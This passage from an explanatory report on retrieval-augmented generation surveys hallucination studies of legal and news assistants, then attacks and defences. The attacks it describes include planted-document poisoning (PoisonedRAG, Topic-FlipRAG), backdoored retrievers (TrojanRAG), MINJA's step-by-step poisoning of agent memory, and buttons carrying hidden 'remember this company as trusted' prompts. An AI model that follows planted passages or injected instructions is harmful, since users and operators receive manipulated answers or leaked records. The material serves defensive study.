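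Training a model to search did not help. Search-R1 and ReSearch, both trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers, moved their citations about as often as the original model did. A third agent, R-Search, was slightly worse on the web-based set. The experiment could only detect differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. Still, the result is unsurprising, because none of the rewards depended on which passage the model cited.

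### Legal research tools

Legal publishers marketed retrieval as a way to stop language models from inventing cases. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions they had publicly registered in advance. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 rested on a false premise.

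They asked three commercial tools the questions between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. The table gives percentages, and its last column excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
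|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | about 17 | about 46 |

Almost half of Ask Practical Law AI's full answers were wrong, as the last column shows, though the earlier columns make it look as safe as Lexis+ AI. It often had no answer because it searched only a collection of practice guides. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

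Legal research tools can cite real cases that don't support their answers. When asked about the opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI described a real case by another judge, probably because one of the parties was called Luther. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI also presented an overturned rule as current law and cited the case that overturned it. A lawyer who only checks that the cited case exists will miss these errors.

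The questions deliberately included hard cases, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use, although general research questions also produced many errors. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its internal tests showed a lower rate. Magesh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 with the same headline range, 17% to 33%.

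LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the tests and launched its successor, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025. The 2024 rates do not apply to these newer products, and the vendors have not published tests that would replace those rates.

At least one case suggests that the problem has persisted beyond the older tools, though it doesn't show how often it happens. In April 2026 a US appeals court, in *United States v. Farris*, criticised a lawyer over a brief prepared with CoCounsel. LLRX reports that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments.

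### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of consumer assistants. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

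EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major factual errors. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

Some errors look like a failure to find or use recent news. The Greek news site Reporter.gr reports that Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it overlooked the May 2025 vote. It also reports that Perplexity said the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing on a story that RTP had covered. The assistants rarely if ever declined to answer, which fits what Joren and colleagues saw when they added retrieval.

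The 45% figure covers many kinds of problem, so it is not a rate of invented facts. The broadcasters also have a reason to mark harshly, because they compete with these assistants for audiences and want them regulated more strictly. They did not test the assistants with search turned off, so the results don't show whether retrieval made the answers better or worse.

The results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC test, but the EBU and BBC say the two are not directly comparable. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish research organisation repeated the exercise and presented similar results in January 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026. All four assistants are still in use, but their makers have replaced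 the models behind them, so the ranking may no longer hold.

Few readers would notice a bad source. A survey for the Reuters Institute's 2026 report on digital news, described in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, found that only 4% of respondents often or always click through from a chatbot to the original, compared with 19% for search engines.

### Does retrieval reduce fabrication?

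A fair test of retrieval compares error rates of 17% or 33% with the rate for the same work done without it. Magesh and colleagues gave their questions to GPT-4 with no access to documents, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. The worst of those tools hallucinated on 33% of questions, so Lexis+ AI's rate of 17% was at most about half of GPT-4's.

Some of that gap may come from other differences. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages it from declining to answer, and nobody outside LexisNexis knows exactly which models and checks Lexis+ AI used. When incomplete answers are excluded, the other two tools, Westlaw's and Ask Practical Law AI, were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

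A randomised trial provides stronger evidence for retrieval. Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. According to AI World (2026), work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations about as often as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Students' productivity rose by between 38% and 140% on five of the tasks. The two tools differed in more than retrieval, so the trial can't show that retrieval caused the whole difference in hallucinations. It also measured the work students handed in, after they had a chance to correct the tool's mistakes.

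## How planted or altered documents change answers

The forged refund policy in the first section is an example of corpus poisoning, in which someone plants or alters documents in a datastore to change later answers. Corpus poisoning is one of several ways to attack a retrieval system. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks by where the attacker first acts.

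| Place of attack | What the attacker does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | Plants or alters documents in the datastore | 42 |
| During retrieval | Tampers with the query, the ranking or the retriever | 5 |
| In the retrieved context | Gives the model instructions through text it retrieves | 1 |
| Extraction from the datastore | Infers or copies private contents | 16 |

The counts show what researchers have studied, not which attacks are most common in practice. Only one paper is listed under instructions in retrieved text because the survey classifies each attack by its first step, and an attacker usually has to start by planting the document that contains the instructions.

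### What a planted passage has to do

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who picks a question and a false answer in advance. The attacker can add a few passages to the datastore but can't read the rest of it, and has no access to the language model. For the attack to work, the retriever must return a planted passage for the target question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it.

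These conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank very high but contains no answer, while a convincing false article may rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. The first was a short text supporting the false answer, which a language model wrote and the researchers tested by giving it alone to a model. The second part, which made the passage match the question, was either the question itself or, if the attacker had the retriever's weights, a version adjusted to bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's.

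They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of target questions that receive the attacker's answer:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i,\mathcal{E}_i)=R_i\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of target questions, $Q_i$ is one of them, $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the set of passages retrieved for it, and $R_i$ is the attacker's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

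The main experiment used 100 questions from Natural Questions and a datastore of 2.7 million genuine passages, to which the researchers added five planted passages per question. The system retrieved five passages for each question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, even though the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. When the researchers planted only one of the two parts, the attack succeeded less often.

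| Planted text | Planted passages among those retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False text only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The full attack succeeded on 99% of questions from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, a set based on Bing searches. With GPT-4, it also succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, as measured by software that looked for the false answer anywhere in the response. When the researchers read GPT-4's responses themselves, they found a success rate of 92%.

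At least 27 of the 97 successes on Natural Questions were on questions the system was already getting wrong, because it had answered only 70% of the targets correctly before the attack. The models are also several generations old.

### Testing the assumptions behind 97%

The attacker in this experiment knows the exact question, but real users word questions in their own way. Zou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rephrase each target question after the passages were in place. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

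An attacker may not need to guess the whole question, only a few of its words. Anyone could guess, for example, that a question about refunds on headphones will include "refund" and "headphones". Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents for each of several hundred scientific queries and varied how many of the query's words the documents contained. For 162 long queries, documents with two randomly chosen words from the query reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time, and documents with four did so 89.5% of the time. The retriever combined BM25 with an older method of comparing meanings. The experiment measured only search results, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed.

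Attackers have more trouble changing answers to related questions than to rephrased ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 paper on attacks that plant a single text, found that its simpler method failed when a user asked about the same fact from a different angle. Its second method planted false background knowledge, which was meant to change the answers to related questions too.

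The attacker also needs a way to get text into the datastore. Zou and colleagues note that anyone can edit Wikipedia, and they cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously alter 6.5% of its articles. But they added their passages to a private copy, where no editor could remove them. The attack succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets, even though the copy held 21 million genuine passages. This shows that a datastore's size gives little protection, but the experiment didn't test how long a false edit would survive on the real site. To plant text among the retailer's private policies, the attacker would have to be an insider or someone whose emails or files the assistant indexes.

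A planted document in the datastore still has to get through the rest of the search. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many published attacks skip two common stages, splitting and reranking. They measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question its best chunk kept after splitting. At a chunk size of 128, PoisonedRAG's best chunk typically kept 32%, while rerankers reliably selected chunks only when they kept about 70% or more. They then designed an attack whose passages make sense on their own wherever the software cuts them, and it kept 81%.

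This criticism is fair for attacks that rely on long documents. It applies less clearly to the original PoisonedRAG experiment, where the false text was about 30 words long. Even with the question added, the passage would normally fit into one chunk of the size discussed above.

The assumption that helps the attacker most is probably the lack of competing evidence. PoisonedRAG planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so false passages could fill every place. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve more than five, genuine passages filled the extra places and the attack's success rate fell. Using an agent that writes its own search queries also lowered the rate, to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO.

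The model will often see planted and genuine documents together. In one of Sung and colleagues' tests, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every query, but a relevant genuine document also remained there for 54.7% of queries, compared with 66.3% before the attack. Which one the model follows depends on the influences described in the previous section, such as what it learned in training. There may also be more than one attacker. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cites benchmarks in which several attackers compete, and where success rates measured with a single attacker can be misleading.

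Later attacks try to change the answer with one planted document instead of five. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, presents a single-document attack that also works on more complex questions. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), such documents tend to present the false answer as a correction or an update, sometimes with a date and signs of authority. The retailer's real new policy also has a recent date and states that it replaces the old one, so the operator can't tell a forged update from a real one by its wording and has to know who added the document.

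### Whole topics, refusals and retrievers

PoisonedRAG changes the answer to a question chosen in advance. An attacker who wants to influence opinion has a harder task, because people can ask about a disputed subject in many ways. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to shift the stance of answers across a whole topic without needing to know the questions people will ask. Xu and colleagues report that the attack scored 0.49 with Qwen2.5 and 0.48 with Llama 3.1 on a set of disputed public issues. These scores measure a shift in stance over many questions, not the percentage of answers that changed sides, so they cannot be compared with PoisonedRAG's 97%.

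This kind of attack may be harder to notice because there is no single correct text to compare with an answer that slightly favors one side, whereas an employee can check a 90-day limit against the signed policy. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 describe attacks on future questions the attacker can't know or on records the attacker hasn't yet seen.

Other attackers try to stop the model from answering. Xu and colleagues describe two methods, Blocker and MutedRAG, that plant documents which lead the model to refuse when it retrieves them. Some documents do this with hidden commands, but Sung and colleagues note earlier work showing that commands aren't necessary. If a competitor used this kind of attack to make a shop's public assistant decline every question about refunds, the operator might well mistake the refusals for caution.

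These attacks all leave the retriever unchanged, but an attacker can also corrupt it, for example by publishing an embedding model that other people download. TrojanRAG, which Xu and colleagues classify as an attack during retrieval, trains a retriever to behave normally unless a query contains a particular trigger, in which case it returns passages the attacker planted. Another attack hides a demographic bias in a reusable encoder. Tests with ordinary questions could easily miss either attack.

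A corrupted retriever can affect every system that uses it, so it reaches much further than a planted document. But this attack is harder to carry out, because a company has to choose the attacker's retriever over one from an established developer. A third approach adds tokens to the user's query so that the query retrieves a false document. The attacker must control what the user sends, which an outsider rarely can.

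### Poisoning an agent's memory

Many agents keep a long-term memory, a datastore of past requests and how the agent handled them. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves similar past requests and uses them as examples. The agent writes this datastore itself, so a user who can influence what it writes can plant records without having permission to edit the datastore.

MINJA, an attack by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, works this way. One of its targets was an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker wants it to return one patient's data when someone asks about another. The attack has three stages:

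1. The attacker sends ordinary-looking requests about the victim, together with a false explanation for why the agent should look under another patient's number.
2. The agent follows the explanation and stores its own reasoning in memory.
3. The attacker repeats this with less and less of the explanation, until the stored record pairs a normal request with the wrong reasoning.

When a doctor later asks about the victim, the agent retrieves these records and copies their reasoning. The doctor's request contains nothing unusual.

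Across three agents built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended false record, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim led to the false reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped one patient for another to 98.9% when it directed a shopping agent to the wrong product.

The attack relies on all users sharing one memory. If each user had their own, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account. The memories in the experiment also started empty or almost empty, which made the false records easier to retrieve.

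*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested how genuine records already in memory affect the attack's success. On GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory and 6.67% of the time with six genuine records, two of which concerned the same patient. On a small Llama model, the rate fell from 52.94% to zero.

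These results do not overturn the original ones, because they come from a single pair of patients and two small models, and the agent retrieved memories by comparing spelling, whereas MINJA mainly used embeddings. But the original paper shows a similar pattern. As the number of harmless requests from other users rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate in the patient test fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, although it stayed above 80% in two other tests. Those requests were unrelated to the victim. Genuine records about the same patient are more likely to displace planted ones from the few retrieved examples, so it makes sense that even two of them helped.

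Other work also suggests that the first figures were too high for real systems. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that MINJA did less well on agents that summarise and select what they store, since a summary may leave out the false reasoning. It then presents an attack designed to survive summarising and selection. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack through corrupted tool results because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would have stopped it.

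*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving memories more freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. A sensible compromise for the hospital might be to let the agent remember how to write database queries but never which patient number to use.

### Claims that an agent cannot check

A false answer does more damage when an agent acts on it. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that look for ways to exploit software vulnerabilities, as security teams do when testing their own systems. These agents read public write-ups by other researchers. Park and colleagues planted false write-ups and recorded whether the agent's strategy came to depend on the false claim.

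They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 real vulnerabilities. Three were well documented, including Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in a widely used logging library. The agent rejected the false write-up in all three cases. The other eight became public after the model's training data ended. The agent accepted the false claim in seven and rejected it in the eighth, where it had enough information about the software to detect the mistake. An earlier Claude model had accepted the false claim in that case.

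A false write-up could lead the agent to give up on a real vulnerability. Several of them described a protection that the software did not have. A company relying on such an agent might conclude that its software was safe and leave the flaw unpatched.

Park and colleagues attribute the results to what the agent can check. It usually rejects claims that contradict the source code it can see. If the code doesn't settle it, the agent may still reject a claim from its own knowledge, and newer models do this more often. It tends to accept claims about how software behaves when running, because it can't refute them from the code or its training. None of the agents tried to check these claims by running a test.

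The explanation is plausible, but no independent test has confirmed it. The researchers assigned vulnerabilities to these categories partly based on whether the agent had adopted the claim, so a close match between category and outcome is unsurprising. The sample is also small. In some of the tests, including those in which Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all adopted the false claims, the researchers withheld correct write-ups on the same problem. A lack of correct write-ups is realistic for the first days after a vulnerability becomes public, when few people have written about it, but much less so a year later.

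On five practice challenges where the agent could check the source code, telling it to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't reduced adoption from 100% to about zero. When the agent has no such source to check, the instruction can make it more cautious but can't provide the right answer. Newer models will have read about these particular vulnerabilities in training, but researchers will keep finding new ones.

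### Attempts on the open web

Researchers ran all of these attacks on their own databases and agents, so the results show what is possible under stated conditions. There is less evidence from public systems. Most of it concerns attempts to influence answers, and little of it covers whether anyone was harmed.

Some of this activity is ordinary marketing. Website owners have long adjusted pages to rank higher in search engines, and many now do the same for AI-written answers. Aggarwal and colleagues named this practice generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023). They found that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%, while keyword stuffing helped little or not at all. A shop does nothing wrong by adding accurate figures to its product page, but if it invents them, it is using the same method to plant a false document,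 and the retriever cannot distinguish the two.

Some organizations try to influence answers more directly by altering what an assistant remembers. In February 2026, Microsoft reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that it had found 50 prompts written for this purpose, from 31 organizations, over 60 days. The prompts were in links and buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

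This method is simpler than MINJA and needs no shared memory, because the user delivers the prompt to their own assistant. The count is good evidence that businesses are trying to plant memories, but it does not show how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether anyone bought something as a result.

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argued that the network was probably meant for machines. The sites were awkward for people to use and had few visitors, yet they published millions of articles a year. The group used the term "LLM grooming" for filling the web with text so that language models absorb it in training or find it in a search. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news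 sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. Most of these references appeared in answers to questions about which reputable outlets had published little. The researchers call such a gap a data void and argue that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because a search found nothing better.

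Much of the difference between a third and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked about specific false stories known to come from the network, sometimes with prompts written to draw out a false answer. This is a reasonable way to test whether chatbots can repeat the stories, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would see them. Neither test can show what the network's owners intended.

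The two explanations are also compatible, since someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish where reliable coverage is thin, as happened with the false write-ups about new vulnerabilities. The best response depends on which explanation matters more. Search providers can block the network's sites if it succeeds mainly by volume. But if it succeeds because nobody else has covered a story, another network could do the same after the first is blocked, and accurate reporting on the subject would do more good.

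## Defences against planted documents

The retailer can act against a forged refund policy at four points: when someone adds it to the datastore, when a search returns it, when the model reads it, and after someone notices a wrong answer. Blocking the forgery at entry protects every later answer, whereas a filter on search results has to catch it again each time someone asks.

### Checking documents at entry

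The simplest control is to let only a few named people add or change a policy. An attacker then has to take over one of their accounts or deceive one of them.

Such controls can fail in less obvious ways. Eric, a blogger on the Taiwanese site iThome, describes several in a 2026 post on data poisoning. An outside collaborator may have edit rights to an official policy. A reviewer may check a file's format but not its content or author. A website that the system copies may change owners but keep its trusted status.

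A provenance record makes these failures easier to catch. It can list each document's author, reviewer and current version, along with the passages made from it. The system can then index only versions that a reviewer has approved. The record also lets the operator tell a forged update from a real one when their wording is equally convincing.

Digital signatures can reveal later changes to a document. The legal department signs the policy with a private key, and the indexing software verifies the signature with the matching public key. If someone has since changed 14 days to 90, verification fails. But a signature does not show that a policy is correct, and a dishonest employee with the key could sign a false one. An attacker who can write directly to the index could change a passage without touching the signed file. *Proof-Carrying Answers*, a method that Xu and colleagues describe in their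 survey, extends cryptographic provenance from the evidence to the answer.

Some tools for keeping such records already exist. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists several, including CamFlow and the CycloneDX Machine Learning Bill of Materials.

These controls suit a private collection. The operator of an assistant that searches the open web can't ask every site to submit its pages for approval. The operator could limit searches to trusted sites, but the assistant would then miss everything those sites don't cover.

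### Filtering search results

Some defences filter out odd text. RAGuard, one of the methods in Xu and colleagues' survey, retrieves extra passages and filters them using perplexity and similarity. A perplexity filter can catch a passage that an attacker has tuned to match a question's embedding, because the tuning often leaves strings of words that no person would write.

It is much less likely to catch a fluent forgery. The perplexity of a passage with $n$ tokens is

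$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{-1/n}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$. Suppose an attacker copies the real refund policy, which is 100 tokens long, and changes only "14" to "90". If the model considers "90" ten times less likely at that point and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of $10^{1/100}$, or about 2.3%. A passage with a perplexity of 16.0 would now have 16.4. A threshold strict enough to reject the forgery would also reject a lot of genuine text.

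Other filters look for passages that the rest of the results do not support. Xu and colleagues report that TrustRAG does this by clustering the passages, and GRADA by measuring how well they connect in a graph. Such filters may catch a lone false claim but can miss several planted passages that support one another. They could also flag the retailer's real new policy on its first day, when every older document still gives 30 days.

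Operators can weight passages by their source instead of judging the text. RA-RAG weights sources by credibility, while ReliabilityRAG looks for a consistent majority among the passages. With credibility weighting, the legal department's folder could count for more than customer emails. Attackers then have a reason to target the most trusted source, though it is usually harder to change. Someone also has to decide which sources to trust on which subjects.

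Xu and colleagues conclude that new attacks increasingly use fluent text that fits the surrounding collection, while many defences still look for anomalies. They recommend relying on where a passage came from, how it behaves across many queries, and whether it changes the answer. A passage that suddenly changes the answers to hundreds of refund questions deserves a review even if it reads normally. A real policy update would trigger the same review, so the filter should alert a person rather than delete the passage.

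### Comparing passages with memory and each other

A model can also weigh the retrieved passages as it writes its answer. Astute RAG reconciles them with the model's own knowledge. InstructRAG has the model write an explanation that separates useful evidence from noise. RAGShield, another method in the survey, checks numerical claims across sources and over time.

Comparing a document with the model's memory works best on facts the model learned well. If a planted page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it conflicts with the learned answer, Canberra, and that conflict is a good reason to doubt the page. For a private policy that changed last week, the model either has no learned answer to compare or has the old 30-day limit, which makes the correct passage look wrong. The agent that Park and colleagues tested had a similar weakness with false write-ups about new vulnerabilities.

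Checking figures over time has the same difficulty. It could flag a jump from 14 days to 90, but it could also flag the genuine change from 30 to 14. Unlike the figures alone, an approval record shows which change is genuine.

### RobustRAG's vote

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limits how much any one passage can affect the answer, whereas the methods above try to identify bad passages. It gives the model the question with one passage at a time. The model answers from that passage alone or abstains, and the system then combines the answers. Xiang and colleagues call this isolate-then-aggregate. A hostile passage can corrupt the answer produced from it, but it can't influence how the model reads the other passages.

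For a multiple-choice question, the system can count votes. Suppose an employee asks whether the refund limit is 14, 30 or 90 days, and the search returns ten passages, two of them hostile. Of the eight genuine passages, five lead the model to answer 14 days, one misleads it into answering 90 days because it describes a 90-day mattress trial, and two don't help.

| | 14 days | 90 days | Abstained |
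|---|---|---|---|
| Eight genuine passages | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Two hostile passages | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The attacker can raise the wrong answer only to three votes, so 14 days wins. This holds whatever the hostile passages contain and wherever they rank. In general, if $v_1$ is the number of genuine votes for the leading answer, $v_2$ is the number for the runner-up, and $k'$ is the number of hostile passages, the leading answer is certain to win when

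$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

Here, $5-1=4$, which is more than 2. The guarantee protects the leading answer from the attacker, but that answer still has to be correct.

The guarantee fails when half or more of the retrieved passages are hostile. If $k'$ of the $k$ passages are hostile, only $k-k'$ are genuine, so their lead can't exceed $k-k'$. The condition therefore requires $k-k'>k'$. If six of the ten are hostile, the other four could all vote for 14 days and still lose six to four. In PoisonedRAG's main experiment, hostile passages could fill every place, leaving no genuine votes.

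Protection can also fail well before half the passages are hostile. In the example, a third hostile passage would push out the lowest-ranked genuine one. If that genuine passage had voted for 14 days, the remaining genuine votes would split four to one, and adding the three hostile votes to the one would produce a four-to-four tie.

This is a serious problem for a company whose policy appears in only one document. If one passage gives the 14-day limit and the others cover different subjects, a single forgery ties the vote at one each. Even with no attacker, five forgotten copies of the old 30-day policy would outvote the new one. Voting suits questions that many independent sources answer, and such questions are more common on the web than in a policy archive.

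### Votes on written answers

Written answers are harder to count because "14 days" and "You have two weeks" mean the same thing. Xiang and colleagues tried two ways of combining them:

- **Keywords:** Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each one at most once per answer. It keeps the common ones and asks the model to answer the question from those keywords alone. In the tests with short answers, a keyword had to appear in a fifth of the answers, up to a maximum of three. With ten answers, it therefore needed two, so a single hostile passage could not introduce a new keyword.
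- **Next-token probabilities:** The system adds up the probabilities that the model gives each token when it reads each passage separately, then chooses the token with the highest total. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. For longer text, if the top two totals are close, the system uses the token that the model would choose without retrieval.

To certify the keyword method, the researchers work out which keywords an attacker could add or remove. They then run the model on every combination of those keywords and record the worst answer. If more than 15 keywords are in doubt, they count the question as uncertified because checking every combination would take too long.

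The main tests used Mistral and Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. The system retrieved ten Google results for each question, and the attacker controlled one of them. On 100 multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, 69% to 71% of answers were certified correct, depending on the model. The figure was 31% to 38% on the open version, where the model writes its own answer, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions.

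For the open version of RealtimeQA, the table compares the certified figures with ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack, all as percentages.

| Model and method | No attack | PoisonedRAG attack | Certified against any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no defence | 69 | 16 | None |
| Mistral, keywords | 71 | 72 | 38 |
| Mistral, next-token probabilities | 62 | 56 | 37 |
| Llama 2, no defence | 61 | 9 | None |
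| Llama 2, keywords | 64 | 64 | 34 |
| Llama 2, next-token probabilities | 61 | 60 | 31 |

A certified accuracy of 38% means that, for 38 of the 100 questions, no text in the hostile passage could make the system answer wrongly. The system may still answer some of the other 62 correctly. With the same model and method, it answered 72% of questions correctly under the attack that the researchers ran. Accuracy against the best possible attack lies between 38% and 72%.

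The certificate also applies only to test questions, because calculating it requires the correct answer and a set of clean passages. An operator who sees a live vote of five to three doesn't know which votes came from hostile passages, so the system can't certify the answer.

### What the isolation costs

Without an attack, question-answering accuracy fell by at most seven percentage points, from 69% to 62%, and in some cases it rose slightly. Putting three passages in each group removed the seven-point loss but weakened the guarantee, because ten passages then made only four groups and one hostile passage could corrupt a quarter of them.

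RobustRAG reduced performance more on longer text. When the models wrote short biographies, another language model scored them out of 100. RobustRAG lowered the scores by between 1 and 15 points, with larger losses when the researchers chose settings for stronger protection.

RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question. The model ran once for each passage, but each run was short, so ten passages did not make the system ten times slower.

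Isolation has another drawback when a question needs several passages. In the earphones example, a model that reads the refund rule and its exception separately may answer "yes" from the first and abstain on the second. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that didn't require combining passages, and suggest splitting more complex questions into simpler ones.

The models were small and are now old, and the main tests allowed only one hostile passage. Certified accuracy fell as the number of hostile passages rose, reaching zero when five out of ten were hostile. The vote's logic does not depend on the model, but a newer model could change both the accuracy and the cost.

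### Testing against an informed attacker

A filter that stops earlier attacks may do little against an attacker who knows about it and can adapt. If an operator filters by perplexity, the attacker can rewrite the planted document until it passes. If the operator removes near-copies, the attacker can plant one document instead of several.

Xu and colleagues found that few papers test defences against an informed attacker, and named RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions. One reason is that researchers have no shared system for testing defences, and each defence paper chooses its own attacks, models and limits on the attacker. Testing against an informed attacker also requires a new attack for each defence, and developers have little incentive to build one that makes their own method look weak.

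RobustRAG partly avoids this problem because its certificate covers any attack within a stated limit on the number of hostile passages. Xiang and colleagues allow the attacker to know the defence, the model, the datastore and even the question. RobustRAG does not enforce the limit, so an operator still needs entry checks or retrieval filters to keep the number of hostile passages small.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. PoisonedRAG's 97% is the rate of false answers, while RobustRAG's 38% is the guaranteed minimum rate of correct answers when one passage is hostile.

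Xu and colleagues propose a common test that lets researchers plug in attacks and defences at each stage. With each result, researchers would report what the attacker knew and could change, whether the attack adapted to the defence, and the effect on speed and ordinary performance. Xu and colleagues specify the test but do not provide working software for it.

### Removing a planted document

When an employee reports a suspicious answer, the operator first has to find the passage that caused it. A log of the retrieved passages narrows the candidates. The model's citation may point to the wrong passage, because a model can cite one it did not use. Xu and colleagues describe two tracing methods. RAGForensics looks for the passages responsible for a malicious answer, and *Who Taught the Lie?* scores each passage using signals from the retrieval and the response.

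Deleting one passage at a time and asking again may not reveal a forgery if the attacker planted several copies, since the remaining copies can still produce the same answer. With provenance records, an operator who finds one forgery can check everything else from the same account.

Deleting a planted file may not be enough, because the system searches passages and embeddings that it made from the file earlier. Eric demonstrated this with a 30-day refund policy. An outside editor added an unreviewed version that allowed 180 days, and the system indexed it. Eric then revoked the false version and restored the original. The search still returned the false policy in all five runs before he rebuilt the index, and in none of five afterwards.

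The system he built kept searching the old copy until someone replaced it, so the result was almost certain. It does not show how often companies make this mistake, but it shows why a source marked "revoked" is poor evidence that the model can no longer read it. A stalled queue or a failed rebuild could leave a real system in the same state.

Eric recommends checking the forged document's whole path through the system. The operator should revoke the source, mark everything made from it as invalid, and rebuild or replace the live index. The operator should then repeat a fixed question to confirm that the search no longer returns the false version. Caches, copies and backups need the same treatment, since restoring an old backup could bring the forgery back. The same applies to any records that an agent with long-term memory wrote after reading the false policy.

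### Where defence research is thin

In their survey, Xu and colleagues counted 64 attack papers and 56 papers mainly about defences. The table compares the two groups by the stage at which each attack or defence first acts.

| Stage | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| During retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| After retrieval, in the model's context | 1 | 21 |
| Access to private contents | 16 | 19 |

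Only four of the defence papers describe defences that act before retrieval. Two of these, RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, help after an attack has succeeded, and the other two deal with provenance or admission to the datastore.

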